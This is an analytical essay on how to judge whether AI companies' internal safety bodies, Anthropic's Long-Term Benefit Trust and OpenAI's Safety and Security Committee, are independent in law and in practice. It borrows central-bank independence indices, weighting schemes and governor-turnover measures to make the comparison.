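# Measuring whether AI developers' internal safety bodies are independent, in law and in practice

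## What independence means and which bodies are in question

Some AI developers have given a body other than management a say over safety. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a handful of outsiders who elect a majority of the company's directors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Safety and Security Committee (the SSC), which belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company and has the authority to hold back a model. Both companies call these bodies independent, and the practical question is what would show an outsider that they are. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes of its progress towards its public purpose that "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and a critic of OpenAI, said in *The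 professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that OpenAI's safety commitments might turn out to be a very big deal or mere "words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which.

Economists have worked on measuring the independence of central banks since about 1980. They score it from statutes or infer it from behaviour, such as how often governors leave office. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) uses both kinds of measure on a sample of up to 72 countries. Neither kind is much use for a company's safety body until it is clear what "independent" means there.

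### From whom, over what, to do what

A body is independent from somebody, over some matter, and with some power to act on it. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Bank Independence* quotes an early plan for the British currency by the economist David Ricardo that specifies all three. Ricardo wanted money to be issued by commissioners whom only a vote of Parliament could remove, and who could never lend to the government. The commissioners would be independent from ministers, though not from Parliament, over the creation of money, with the power to refuse the government a loan.

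A body's principal is the party from which it should be independent. For a central bank, the principal is the government. A safety body in an AI company may have several principals, including the managers, the founders, the investors and perhaps the state, and it can be independent of one but not the others. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that several of the company's suppliers bought shares too. Yet under the prospectus for that sale, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Trustees whom investors cannot pressure might still defer to the founders. The state can also support a safety body. OpenAI's nonprofit must notify California's attorney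 general before any material change to the SSC's authority, which makes it harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee quietly.

A body can be independent in its goals, its means, its staff and its money, among other things. Staff and money are easy to overlook, but a committee with every right to examine a new model may have nobody to read the test results. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group's report on OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any dedicated personnel for overseeing the company, and pointed out that the SSC consists of part-time board members. The lack of public evidence only weakly suggests that there are no such staff, but a committee without them depends on the company for most of what it knows.

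A body's powers can range from giving advice, through delaying or vetoing a decision, to replacing the directors who made it. These powers are easy to confuse. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German-language Wall Street Journal report, says the Trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) interprets the prospectus as giving the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, so that they work mainly through advice and their choice of directors. Both accounts can be right if the trustees can stop only certain decisions, or can stop them only through the directors. The ability to dismiss a majority of a board is a strong power, but it may be slow to use against a launch planned for next week.

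Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), drew the standard distinction between independence in goals and independence in means. A central bank has goal independence when it decides for itself what monetary policy should ultimately achieve, for instance that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence when it is free to choose how to pursue its goals. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government set its goals but let it choose how to meet them. A bank ordered to make the money stock grow at a given rate would have neither. Debelle and Fischer argued that a central bank should have clear goals set for it, so that it can answer for the results, and should be free to choose the means.

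Neither AI body chooses its own goal. The Trust shares Anthropic's purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The SSC serves the mission of OpenAI's nonprofit, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This resembles the New Zealand arrangement, except that the New Zealand contract was precise enough to show whether a governor had missed its target. It is hard to name a result that would show that the trustees had failed to serve the long-term benefit of humanity. Goals this vague leave much of their meaning to whoever applies them. In practice, both bodies probably have more freedom over their goals than their documents suggest, which makes them harder to hold to account.

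### Why a government or a company would delegate

Governments delegate monetary policy because they are tempted to break their own promises of low inflation. If firms and unions agree wages believing such a promise, and prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and output rises for a while. Debelle and Fischer use a standard equation for this, y = y* + β(π − πᵉ) + ε, in which y is output, y* is output at full employment, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that people expected, β is the strength of the response and ε is a chance shock to supply. Apart from the shock, output moves only when inflation differs from what people expected, so the government is tempted to surprise them. But people can see the temptation and come to expect higher inflation. Output then returns to y*, and the country has more inflation with no gain in output. One way out is to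 hand the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, and who will keep the promise when, in the words of Money and Banking's *A Primer on Central Bank Independence* (2015), it is "highly unpopular". The government can still take the decision back by changing the law. Cukierman and colleagues open their paper with a children's story in which Frog puts the cookies in a box on a high shelf, and Toad remarks that they can climb the ladder. Delegation makes it slower for the government to take back the decision, and more visible when it does.

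A developer's safety promise is similar. Before a model exists, the company promises to hold it back if it proves dangerous. Once the model exists, it is worth a great deal of money and a rival is close behind. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, said the real test of Anthropic's and OpenAI's duty to the public comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". A body that does not share in the profits has less reason to give way at that point.

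The analogy is loose, though. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, so a broken promise shows up fairly soon, but a company's skipped safety precaution may come to light only when something goes wrong, if at all. Debelle and Fischer also point out that economists first used the temptation argument to support a fixed monetary rule, and a rule needs only technicians to carry it out. An AI company could likewise publish risk thresholds and stick to them. A separate body with discretion is useful where the rule gives the wrong result or doesn't cover the case. The SSC has such discretion under OpenAI's agreement with California, and can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

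### Independence in law and in practice

De jure (legal) independence is the independence a body's charter grants it. "Charter" here means all the documents that set the body's powers: the certificate of incorporation, bylaws, a trust agreement, a committee charter, and binding agreements with authorities. De facto (actual) independence is the independence the body shows in practice.

A body's independence in practice can differ from its independence in law, and Cukierman and colleagues gave two reasons why this happens with central banks. First, laws cannot specify who decides in every situation. At best tradition fills the gaps, and at worst power politics does. Second, practice may depart from the law even where the law is explicit. Independence then depends heavily on informal arrangements, the quality of the bank's research department and the personalities of its leaders. The first reason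 probably applies more strongly to AI companies than to central banks, because the companies' safety bodies are only a few years old and have had little time to develop traditions.

An invented case helps show what a measure of independence should pick up. Suppose a panel of tenured professors chooses its own successors, and nobody at the company can dismiss them or cut their pay, but they can only write memoranda. The panel is entirely free, but the company can ignore it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), a post on the website AI Lab Watch, raised this worry about the Trust. Stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. Because Anthropic had not published the details of the arrangement at the time, the post could establish little more than a doubt.

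A committee that can stop any launch may hesitate to do so if the chief executive appoints its members and can remove them at will. Looking only at its powers would therefore overstate its independence. The SSC began with a similar membership, but it could only make recommendations. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year, six of its nine members were the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior employees.

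Independence is hardest to measure in a body that agrees with management because it is persuaded. Such a body might review forty launches in five years and block none because the company prepared each one well. A committee controlled by management would have the same record. So would a committee that managers fear, because they would submit only launches they expected it to approve. These bodies differ in what they would do about a launch they thought unsafe, which outsiders rarely see. The number of vetoes is therefore poor evidence, by itself, of whether a body is independent.

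Independence is also separate from competence, openness and good intentions. Ben Bernanke, who once chaired the US Federal Reserve and joined the Trust in July 2026, would know as much about central banking even if he owed his seat to Anthropic's chief executive, but he would be less independent. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC, declined to tell O'Brien in 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. This confidentiality makes the committee harder to assess from outside, but not less independent. Founders can sincerely want a check on themselves and still design one they can undo.

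### The Trust and the SSC

The Trust first appeared as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in the papers of an early investment round in 2021. Anthropic announced it in its present form in September 2023 and called it an experiment. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a stated purpose instead of a set of beneficiaries. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the Trust as outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company chose the first trustees and that the trustees choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. The Trust is designed to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in Anthropic. Through a special class of stock, Class T, the trustees elect and can remove the Class T directors, for whom four of the seven board seats are reserved. One of those four seats was vacant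 in early October 2026, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

In July 2026, Anthropic described the trustees as independent of the company's management and investors. It did not mention the founders as a group, though two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are part of management as chief executive and president. Anthropic does not expect the Trust to step into day-to-day decisions. In the 2023 announcement, the company reserved the Trust for long-range matters and extreme events, such as whether the company's leaders have reason to test a model for catastrophic risks before they rush it to market.

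OpenAI's board created the SSC on 28 May 2024. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) recast it as an "independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Kolter, with authority to delay a release and without Altman or the employees as members. The SSC's present position dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the SSC as a committee of the nonprofit's board and bars its chair from the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out much the same conditions.

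The SSC's principal is thus the company's management and, behind it, the investors, whose financial interests the directors are not allowed to consider in matters of safety and security. Still, there is little separation between the committee and the company. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. That month the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, but made him only a non-voting observer at the company. The SSC's members are directors who can act on a release themselves, whereas Anthropic's trustees choose the directors who act.

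Neither body is a safety team. Safety teams are employees who test models, build safeguards and study how systems fail, and management hires them, sets their budgets and can reorganise them. In May 2024, the month it created the SSC, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". In the September announcement that made the SSC independent, OpenAI also said it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams. Such teams matter to an oversight body because they and the company's leaders supply most of its information. But a safety researcher's departure does not vacate a seat on the SSC, so it should not count towards the committee's turnover rate.

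## How legal independence indices turn a statute into a number

A legal independence index is a number from 0 to 1, calculated by scoring a fixed set of features in a charter and combining the scores. The best-known one for central banks is the CWN index, named after its creators, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti. They scored only a few narrow features that a reader can identify in a law with little judgment. They left out what they knew about how each country applied its law, because they wanted to measure practice separately. A central bank can therefore score well even if the president regularly dismisses its governor, as long as the statute forbids it.

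### The CWN index step by step

The index has 16 variables in four groups. Four variables concern the governor: the length of the term, who appoints the governor, who can dismiss the governor and on what grounds, and whether the governor may hold another government office. Three concern how policy is made: who sets monetary policy, who has final authority in a conflict with the government, and whether the bank actively helps draw up the government's budget. One covers the bank's objectives. The remaining eight cover limits on lending to the government, since a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can make the bank print money to pay for its deficits.

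For each variable, the index lists the provisions a law might contain and gives each a fixed score, or anchor, from 0 for the least independence to 1 for the most. These are all the anchors for the governor.

| Question | Provision in the law | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Length of term | More than eight years | 1.00 |
| | Six to eight years | 0.75 |
| | Five years | 0.50 |
| | Four years | 0.25 |
| | Less than four years, or as long as the appointer chooses | 0.00 |
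| Who appoints | The bank's board | 1.00 |
| | A council of the bank's board, the executive and the legislature | 0.75 |
| | The legislature | 0.50 |
| | The executive collectively, such as a council of ministers | 0.25 |
| | One or two members of the executive | 0.00 |
| Dismissal | No provision for dismissal | 1.00 |
| | Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.83 |
| | At the discretion of the bank's board | 0.67 |
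| | At the legislature's discretion | 0.50 |
| | Unconditional dismissal by the legislature possible | 0.33 |
| | At the executive's discretion | 0.17 |
| | Unconditional dismissal by the executive possible | 0.00 |
| Other government offices | Forbidden | 1.00 |
| | Only with the executive's permission | 0.50 |
| | No rule against them | 0.00 |

Suppose a law gives the governor a five-year term, leaves the appointment to the legislature, allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, and bars the governor from other government offices. These provisions score 0.50, 0.50, 0.83 and 1.00, for an average of 0.7075. The governor group has a weight of 0.20 in the index, so the provisions add 0.20 × 0.7075 = 0.1415 to the bank's score.

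Policy formulation and objectives have a weight of 0.15 each, and the limits on lending have the remaining 0.50. Within policy formulation, the final word in a conflict counts for half, and the other two variables for a quarter each. The weight on lending breaks down as follows:

- 0.15 for limits on advances, which are plain loans to the government
- 0.10 for limits on securitized lending, in which the bank lends by taking government securities
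- 0.10 for who controls the terms of the loans
- 0.05 for who may borrow
- 0.025 for each of four details: the unit in which the law states the limit, the maturity of loans, the interest rate, and any ban on trading government securities in the primary market, where the government first sells them

To complete the example, suppose that under the invented law the bank alone formulates monetary policy (1.00), the executive can overrule it after due process and a possible protest (0.20), and the bank has no influence on the budget (0). The policy group scores 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.35, which adds 0.0525 to the total. The law also lists full employment as a goal alongside price stability. Because the two might conflict, this scores 0.40 and adds 0.06. Both kinds of lending have strict limits (0.67 each), the charter fixes the terms (0.67), and only the central government may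 borrow (1.00). The law sets its lending limit as a share of government revenue (0.33), requires repayment within a year (0.67), has no provision on interest (0.25), and lets the bank buy securities in the primary market (0). Together, the lending provisions add about 0.316.

The invented bank scores 0.57 in total. It would rank fourth among the 72 central banks that Cukierman and colleagues ranked for the 1980s, behind those of West Germany (0.69), Switzerland (0.64) and Austria (0.61). Poland's came last with 0.10, and the median was about a third in both industrial and developing countries. More than half of the invented bank's points come from rules on lending, which have no obvious counterpart in the charter of an AI safety body.

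A high CWN score does not always mean more freedom from the government. The objectives variable scores highest where the law puts price stability first. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti acknowledged that this variable, unlike those on the governor and on policy, measures the strength of the bank's mandate against inflation. A law that dictates price stability as the bank's only goal therefore raises the score, even though it removes what Debelle and Fischer call goal independence.

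### Other indices and what they correct

The CWN index covers the governor but not the rest of the board, so it would miss a government that packs the board with its own officials, who can then outvote a well-protected governor. A year earlier, in 1991, Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini had published an index that does cover the board. *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (Adrian, Khan and Menand, 2024) describes the 1991 index's fifteen items, nearly all of them yes-or-no questions.

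Eight of the questions measure political independence. They include whether the bank's board appoints the governor, whether board members serve for more than five years, whether the government has a right to take part in the board's decisions, and whether it must approve them. Seven questions measure economic independence: five on credit to the government, one on who sets the discount rate (the rate at which the central bank lends to commercial banks), and one on banking supervision. A bank gets one point for each answer that favours independence, except that having no part in supervision earns two, so the maximum is 16. The United States, Switzerland and Germany scored 13, and New Zealand and Portugal scored 3.

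With yes-or-no questions, the coder doesn't have to decide whether a dismissal clause should score 0.17 or zero. But these questions lose detail, because a six-year term counts the same as a fourteen-year term. More seriously, the index has no question on dismissal, so a bank loses no points if a minister can sack its governor at will.

In *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design* (2022), the economist Davide Romelli set out to combine the two indices and fill the gaps in both. The resulting index scores 42 criteria in six dimensions. Four dimensions match the CWN groups, except that the governor group now also covers the board. The other two are financial independence, which includes who approves the bank's budget and who decides what happens to its profits, and reporting and disclosure. Cukierman and colleagues gave each bank one score per decade, based on the law in force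 for at least half of it. Romelli instead recomputed the score every time a law changed. Of 2,490 changes to central bank laws in 155 countries between 1972 and 2017, 286 altered the score. *Notes on the Central Bank Independence* (Romelli, 2024) extends the data to cover 1923 to 2023.

Romelli weights the six dimensions equally, and the criteria equally within each dimension, so a criterion counts for less the more criteria its dimension contains. The dimension on objectives has only one criterion, which makes up a sixth of the total score. The rules on dismissing the governor are one of fourteen criteria in their dimension, so they make up 1/84 of the total, or 1.2%, compared with 5% in the CWN index.

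Adrian and colleagues, writing for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tried to set the weights by surveying central banks. They scored the law on ten metrics, with no partial credit, and asked senior officials at 193 monetary authorities to rate the importance of each metric from 0 ("should not be considered") to 5 ("critical"). They received 87 responses, 20 of them from governors and 37 from general counsels or heads of legal departments. Financial independence, which the CWN index leaves out, was rated highest, with 64 of the 87 respondents calling it critical.

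The survey replaces the researchers' own opinions with those of people who work under these laws, but those people have an interest in the answer, since more financial independence means more control over their own institutions' money. They also come disproportionately from rich countries. Responses came from 80% of European countries and 17% of African ones, though ratings differed only slightly between regions. Respondents also rated the metrics similarly, with averages from about 4.1 for a ban on short-term lending to the government to 4.7 for financial independence. Weights in proportion to those averages would range only from 9.5% to 10.8%, which is close to weighting the metrics equally.

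The metrics themselves probably matter more than the weights. A governor counts as independent only if the law meets every one of five conditions:

- a term longer than the electoral cycle
- some role for people outside the executive in the appointment
- dismissal by government officials only for cause, and not over policy
- pay for the job
- a ban on holding other high executive office

Of the 151 monetary authorities scored, 58% could set monetary policy independently of the executive, but only 25% had an independent governor by this test, and 17% had an independent governing body.

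### What the scores show since 1970

The political scientist Ana Carolina Garriga has applied the CWN coding most widely, to central bank laws in 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. In *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World*, Garriga (2025) finds 426 reforms that affected independence. Of these, 345 raised the weighted index and 74 lowered it. Another six raised some variables and lowered others without changing the total, and the direction of one is unknown. Reforms peaked at 142 in the 1990s, many of them in newly independent or democratizing countries. The world average has stayed between 0.58 and 0.60 since 2010.

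The average has stayed steady even though individual scores have moved a good deal. Of the 174 reforms since 2000, 42 (24%) reduced the score, compared with 32 of 252 (13%) before 2000. Belarus, Ecuador, Turkmenistan and Venezuela cut their central banks' independence substantially between 2000 and 2023, while Croatia, Morocco and Pakistan were among those that raised it. Romelli's data look somewhat more favourable for recent years, with 35 increases and 7 decreases after 2016, according to IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt.

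Since 2000, legislators have generally strengthened price stability as an objective, the central bank's role in policy and the limits on lending. On average they have not improved the protection of governors, and in Latin America and the Caribbean that protection has weakened. A country's total score can therefore rise without any change in how easily its government can replace the governor.

Garriga's broader coverage showed that earlier, smaller datasets had made the world's central banks look more independent than they were. The laws missing from those datasets were mostly hard to find, and they tended to come from more authoritarian countries with less independent central banks.

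### Coders who read the same law differently

A score depends on who interprets the law. In *Measuring Central Bank Independence*, Mangano (1998) compared the two indices economists then used most and separated the reasons they differed. Mangano found an "impressive" spread from the interpretation of the laws, a "major" spread from the choice of criteria, and a "negligible" one from the weights. Romelli cites Mangano's finding that 40% of the criteria in the Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini index are absent from the CWN index. The differences are large enough to cast doubt on research that relies on the scores. When Mangano related the rankings from various indices to inflation and other outcomes, 87.5% of the estimated coefficients were not statistically significant.

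The scoring rules for dismissal show how easily readings can diverge. Cukierman and colleagues give 0.50 where dismissal is "at legislature's discretion" and 0.33 where the legislature can dismiss "unconditionally", but the difference is hard to identify. Romelli redefined the 0.50 category as dismissal for policy reasons, and gives 0.33 where dismissal is at the legislature's discretion. A statute with that wording therefore scores 0.50 under Cukierman and colleagues' rules and 0.33 under Romelli's. If dismissal is at the executive's discretion, the scores are 0.17 and 0 respectively.

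Central banks and outside coders can disagree too. In an IMF survey, several central banks reported price stability as their primary objective, but Adrian and colleagues read the banks' laws differently. Two research officers scored the laws for the study and checked each other's work, which catches slips but does not settle what an ambiguous clause means.

Recent datasets agree fairly well. Garriga's scores correlate at 0.91 with the original CWN scores, 0.88 with a set compiled by the political scientists Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks, and 0.75 with Romelli's. Garriga traces most of the mismatches to reforms that other coders missed or dated differently, and to some differences in scoring. Even with a correlation of 0.75, two datasets can score a particular bank very differently. Eijffinger and de Haan, in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, compared several legal indices,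 mostly based on the CWN index, and found "striking differences" for some central banks. Such errors may average out in a study of 150 countries, but not in a comparison of two institutions.

### Where the law is silent

No law covers everything, and the anchors treat omissions inconsistently. In the CWN index, a law with no provision for dismissing the governor scores 1.00, more than one that expressly limits dismissal to reasons unrelated to policy. A law with no rule about other government offices scores 0. A charter without objectives scores 0.20, one that does not mention the interest on loans to the government scores 0.25, and one that does not mention their maturity scores 0. Many laws also have no separate provision on who wins a conflict with the government. For these laws, Cukierman and colleagues scored the variable on their impression from reading the whole law, so the most heavily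 weighted variable in its group loses the precision they were aiming for.

Giving a statute full marks when it doesn't mention dismissal makes sense if nobody can then remove the governor. But a court might decide that whoever appoints the governor can also remove them. If ministers make the appointment, the right score would then be close to zero.

A coder who cannot tell what the law provides may treat the answer as missing. Cukierman and colleagues spread the weight of missing answers proportionally over the remaining variables, and every bank they scored had answers for at least 70% of the total weight. For the invented bank above, suppose the law omits dismissal. Three scores for the governor group are then defensible, though the published index would show only one: 0.75 if the coder takes the silence as protection, 0.67 if the coder treats the answer as missing, and 0.50 if the coder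 assumes that the executive can dismiss at will.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

Cukierman and colleagues chose the weights they considered "most plausible". Adrian and colleagues object that these weights make lending half the index. In their example, a bank with no say over monetary policy and no power to lend scores 0.5 on policy formulation and lending, while a bank that has full control over policy but may lend within very strict limits scores only 0.416. They give the question of who formulates policy a weight of 5%, but under the original paper's rules it is 3.75% (a quarter of 0.15). Using that weight would lower the second score to about 0.40 and slightly strengthen their objection.

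Even with equal weights, a researcher has to decide which things to weight equally. Before the final step, Cukierman and colleagues combine their 16 variables into eight, five of which concern lending. Weighting those eight equally gives lending 62.5% of the total, the figure Romelli reports for Cukierman's index. Garriga's unweighted version instead averages the four groups, which gives lending 25%.

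The choice can change which of two banks scores as more independent. Bank A in the table below has a secure governor and controls its own policy, but the government can borrow from it easily. Bank B has a weakly protected governor and little say over policy, but strict limits on lending. The group scores are invented, and for simplicity every lending variable gets its group's score.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
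|---|---|---|
| Governor | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Policy formulation | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Objectives | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Limits on lending | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| **Total with CWN weights (lending 50%)** | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| **Total with eight equal variables (lending 62.5%)** | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| **Total with four equal groups (lending 25%)** | 0.65 | 0.50 |

With CWN weights, Bank A gets 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.54, and Bank B leads by 0.09. With equal weights on the four groups, Bank A leads by 0.15, although neither law has changed. If the other three groups keep their CWN proportions to one another, Bank B leads only when the weight on lending is above about 41%.

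Changing the weights can reverse a ranking like this only if each bank outscores the other in at least one group. Actual central bank laws may seldom differ as sharply as these two, which would fit with Mangano's finding that weights made a negligible difference. Cukierman and colleagues also report that their index correlates highly with an equally weighted version. Critics of the weights may therefore be focusing on the wrong problem in comparisons across dozens of countries. With only two bodies to compare, it is safer to publish the score for each group and try several sets of weights.

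### When one missing power voids the rest

All these indices add up points, so strength in one area can offset weakness in another. That is reasonable for a loan's length and interest, but less so for powers that depend on each other. Suppose the legislature amends the invented law to let the finance minister dismiss the governor at any time, for any reason. The governor still has a five-year term on paper, but now serves only as long as the minister likes. The score for dismissal falls from 0.83 to 0, but the average for the governor group falls only from 0.71 to 0.50, and the whole index from 0.57 to 0.53.

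Adrian and colleagues give a starker example, in which a governor appointed by the bank's board for ten years and barred from holding other offices earns 0.15 of the available 0.20, even if the executive can dismiss the governor without a reason. The same governor would score zero on their own composite metric.

An all-or-nothing metric exaggerates in the other direction, because it scores partial protection as none. A governor who has every protection but whose term is one year too short scores the same as one whom a minister can replace at will. A central bank that may lend to the government only in a war or a natural disaster fails the test on short-term lending, as does one that may lend whenever the government asks.

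A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, is a possible compromise. Any zero makes the whole group's score zero, but partial scores still count. For the invented governor, it gives (0.50 × 0.50 × 0.83 × 1.00)^(1/4) = 0.67 before the amendment and 0 after it. But it would also give zero to a governor with perfect protection whose law merely lacks a rule about holding other offices. Someone still has to judge which provisions the others depend on.

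The IMF index makes that judgment within each metric but adds up the ten metrics in the usual way. A central bank that could only advise the government on monetary policy would fail one metric, but it would still score about 0.9 if it passed the other nine.

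## Governor turnover and other measures of actual independence

A law that protects a governor from dismissal doesn't stop a minister from asking the governor to resign, or the governor from agreeing. Argentina's law set a four-year term when Cukierman and colleagues studied it, but by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989 the average Argentine governor lasted about a year. Legal indices leave out customs like this by design. To measure them, researchers have counted departures, questioned specialists, searched reports for signs of pressure, and looked at who was appointed.

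### The turnover rate and its threshold

The turnover rate is the number of departures from an office divided by the years observed. Eight changes of governor in forty years give a rate of 8/40 = 0.20 a year, or an average tenure of five years. For a body with several members, the divisor is seat-years, where a seat-year is one seat observed for one year. If three people leave a five-seat committee in four years, its rate is 3/(5 × 4) = 0.15.

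Cukierman and colleagues found that governor turnover rates for 1950 to 1989 ranged from 0.03 in Iceland, which changed its governor once in 29 years, to 0.93 in Argentina. The highest rate in any industrial country was 0.20, in Spain and Japan, and more than half of the developing countries exceeded it.

According to the paper, independence declines seriously once the turnover rate passes a threshold between 0.20 and 0.25. Elections in most countries are at least four years apart, so at rates above 0.25 the typical governor spends less time in office than a government does. Such a governor is easier to influence and has little reason to start policies whose benefits will come only after the next election. Each vacancy also lets the government choose someone more compliant. It might even appoint a governor known for independence, exploit that reputation for a while, and then replace them.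 But a governor who outlasts several governments and keeps prices stable may become so well respected that ministers hesitate to challenge them.

The threshold comes from this reasoning about elections. Companies have no electoral cycle, so it doesn't carry over directly to an AI safety body. Even for central banks, it is only a rough dividing line. Cukierman and colleagues doubted that differences below it revealed much, so the gap between the Netherlands (0.05) and Austria (0.15) may mean nothing. Turnover rates varied far more among developing countries, where high turnover went with high inflation.

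Turnover rates are also based on very few departures. Eight departures in forty years give a rate of 0.20 a year, but if departures came at random, at a constant underlying rate, the 95% interval would run from 0.09 to 0.39. Two departures in ten years give the same rate, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.72. Governors with fixed terms leave more regularly than this, so the intervals are probably too wide for them, but a single decade still can't place a country on one side of the threshold with any confidence. Averaging over a longer period can hide changes in the rate. Uruguay's rate fell from 1.03 in 1960–71 to 0.30 in the 1980s, and its average of 0.48 over all the years with data describes neither period.

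### Separating political departures from routine ones

A governor who leaves a week after a new president takes office adds as much to the raw turnover rate as one who retires. Cukierman and colleagues expected departures around a change of government to be more worrying, but left the question for later work. In 1995 Cukierman and Webb measured these departures with what they called political vulnerability, the share of changes of government followed within six months by a change of governor. If a country changes its government ten times and gets a new governor within six months of four of those changes, its vulnerability is 0.4.

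Some of these departures will be coincidences. At a turnover rate of 0.20 per year, the chance of a departure in any given six months is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. A country whose governors' departures had nothing to do with politics would still score about 0.1, so only a score above that suggests political influence.

The measure also depends on governments changing. In Turkey, President Erdogan's quarrel with the central bank over interest rates led to several governors in quick succession. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) reports that Murat Uysal served from July 2019 to November 2020 and Naci Agbal from then until March 2021. Two departures in about 20 months is a rate of 1.2 a year, but neither adds to Turkey's measured political vulnerability, because the president stayed the same. The measure would likewise miss departures from a company's safety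 body while the chief executive stays the same.

Differences in the length of legal terms also distort the raw rate. If every governor leaves on schedule, three-year terms produce a rate of 0.33 and eight-year terms produce 0.125. In 2008 Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan corrected for this by studying irregular turnover, in which a governor leaves before the legal term ends. By this measure, a country whose governors all complete their terms scores zero, however long the terms are.

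The title of their paper asks whether high inflation causes central bankers to lose their jobs. If it does, the link between turnover and inflation is weaker evidence than it looks. A government that dismisses a governor for failing to control inflation may be enforcing the bank's mandate.

Counting governors who leave before their legal terms end can also misclassify particular departures. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) gives two examples. Philipp Hildebrand resigned early as head of the Swiss National Bank in 2012, after a controversy over a currency purchase by his wife. This would count as irregular turnover, although it had nothing to do with a wish to change monetary policy. Raghuram Rajan left the Reserve Bank of India in 2016 at the end of a three-year term, which would count as regular turnover. But every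 governor there had received a two-year extension for two decades, and Rajan had come under public attack in the weeks before the announcement. The measure should therefore count Rajan's departure as irregular, rather than Hildebrand's.

A dismissal also does less damage if the successor is just as independent. Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a “Disobedient” Central Bank Governor with a “Docile” One*, pointed out that the turnover rate combines the removal of a governor who challenges the government with the arrival of one who won't. They counted premature exits as removals and new governors from the executive branch as allies. Only premature exits and replacements with allies raised inflation. A raw turnover rate also counts routine replacements at the end of a term, so it includes many departures that have no bearing on independence.

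A governor's previous job in the executive branch is easy to check, but it is a crude sign of loyalty to the government. A government can find an ally in a private bank or among the central bank's own staff, and a former official may be willing to disagree with old colleagues.

### Governors who stay because they comply

All these refinements concern governors who leave, but a government has no reason to remove a governor who does what it wants. Low turnover is therefore consistent with both independence and compliance. Cukierman and colleagues acknowledged this and thought compliance probably explained some of the lowest rates in their data, naming Iceland, Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom.

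Two hypothetical central banks are each observed for thirty years. At both, every governor completes a ten-year term and hands over to a deputy from inside the bank. Each country changes its government six times, never in the six months before a change of governor. Twelve times in each country, the finance minister wants lower interest rates than the bank's staff recommend.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
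|---|---|---|
| Turnover rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Political vulnerability | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Irregular departures | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Successors from the executive branch | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Disputes in which the governor followed the staff's advice | 11 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Suppose two central banks score the same on every measure based on governors' departures or successors, but Bank A's governors nearly always resist the minister and Bank B's never do. Only the record of disputes would distinguish them, and disagreements at Bank B may never become public, because a governor who always gives way has no need to argue.

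Turnover can even rank such banks in the wrong order. If Bank A's government lost patience with its governor and dismissed them, Bank A's turnover would rise above Bank B's. The dismissal would be good evidence that the office was poorly protected, but it would also suggest that the governor had been independent.

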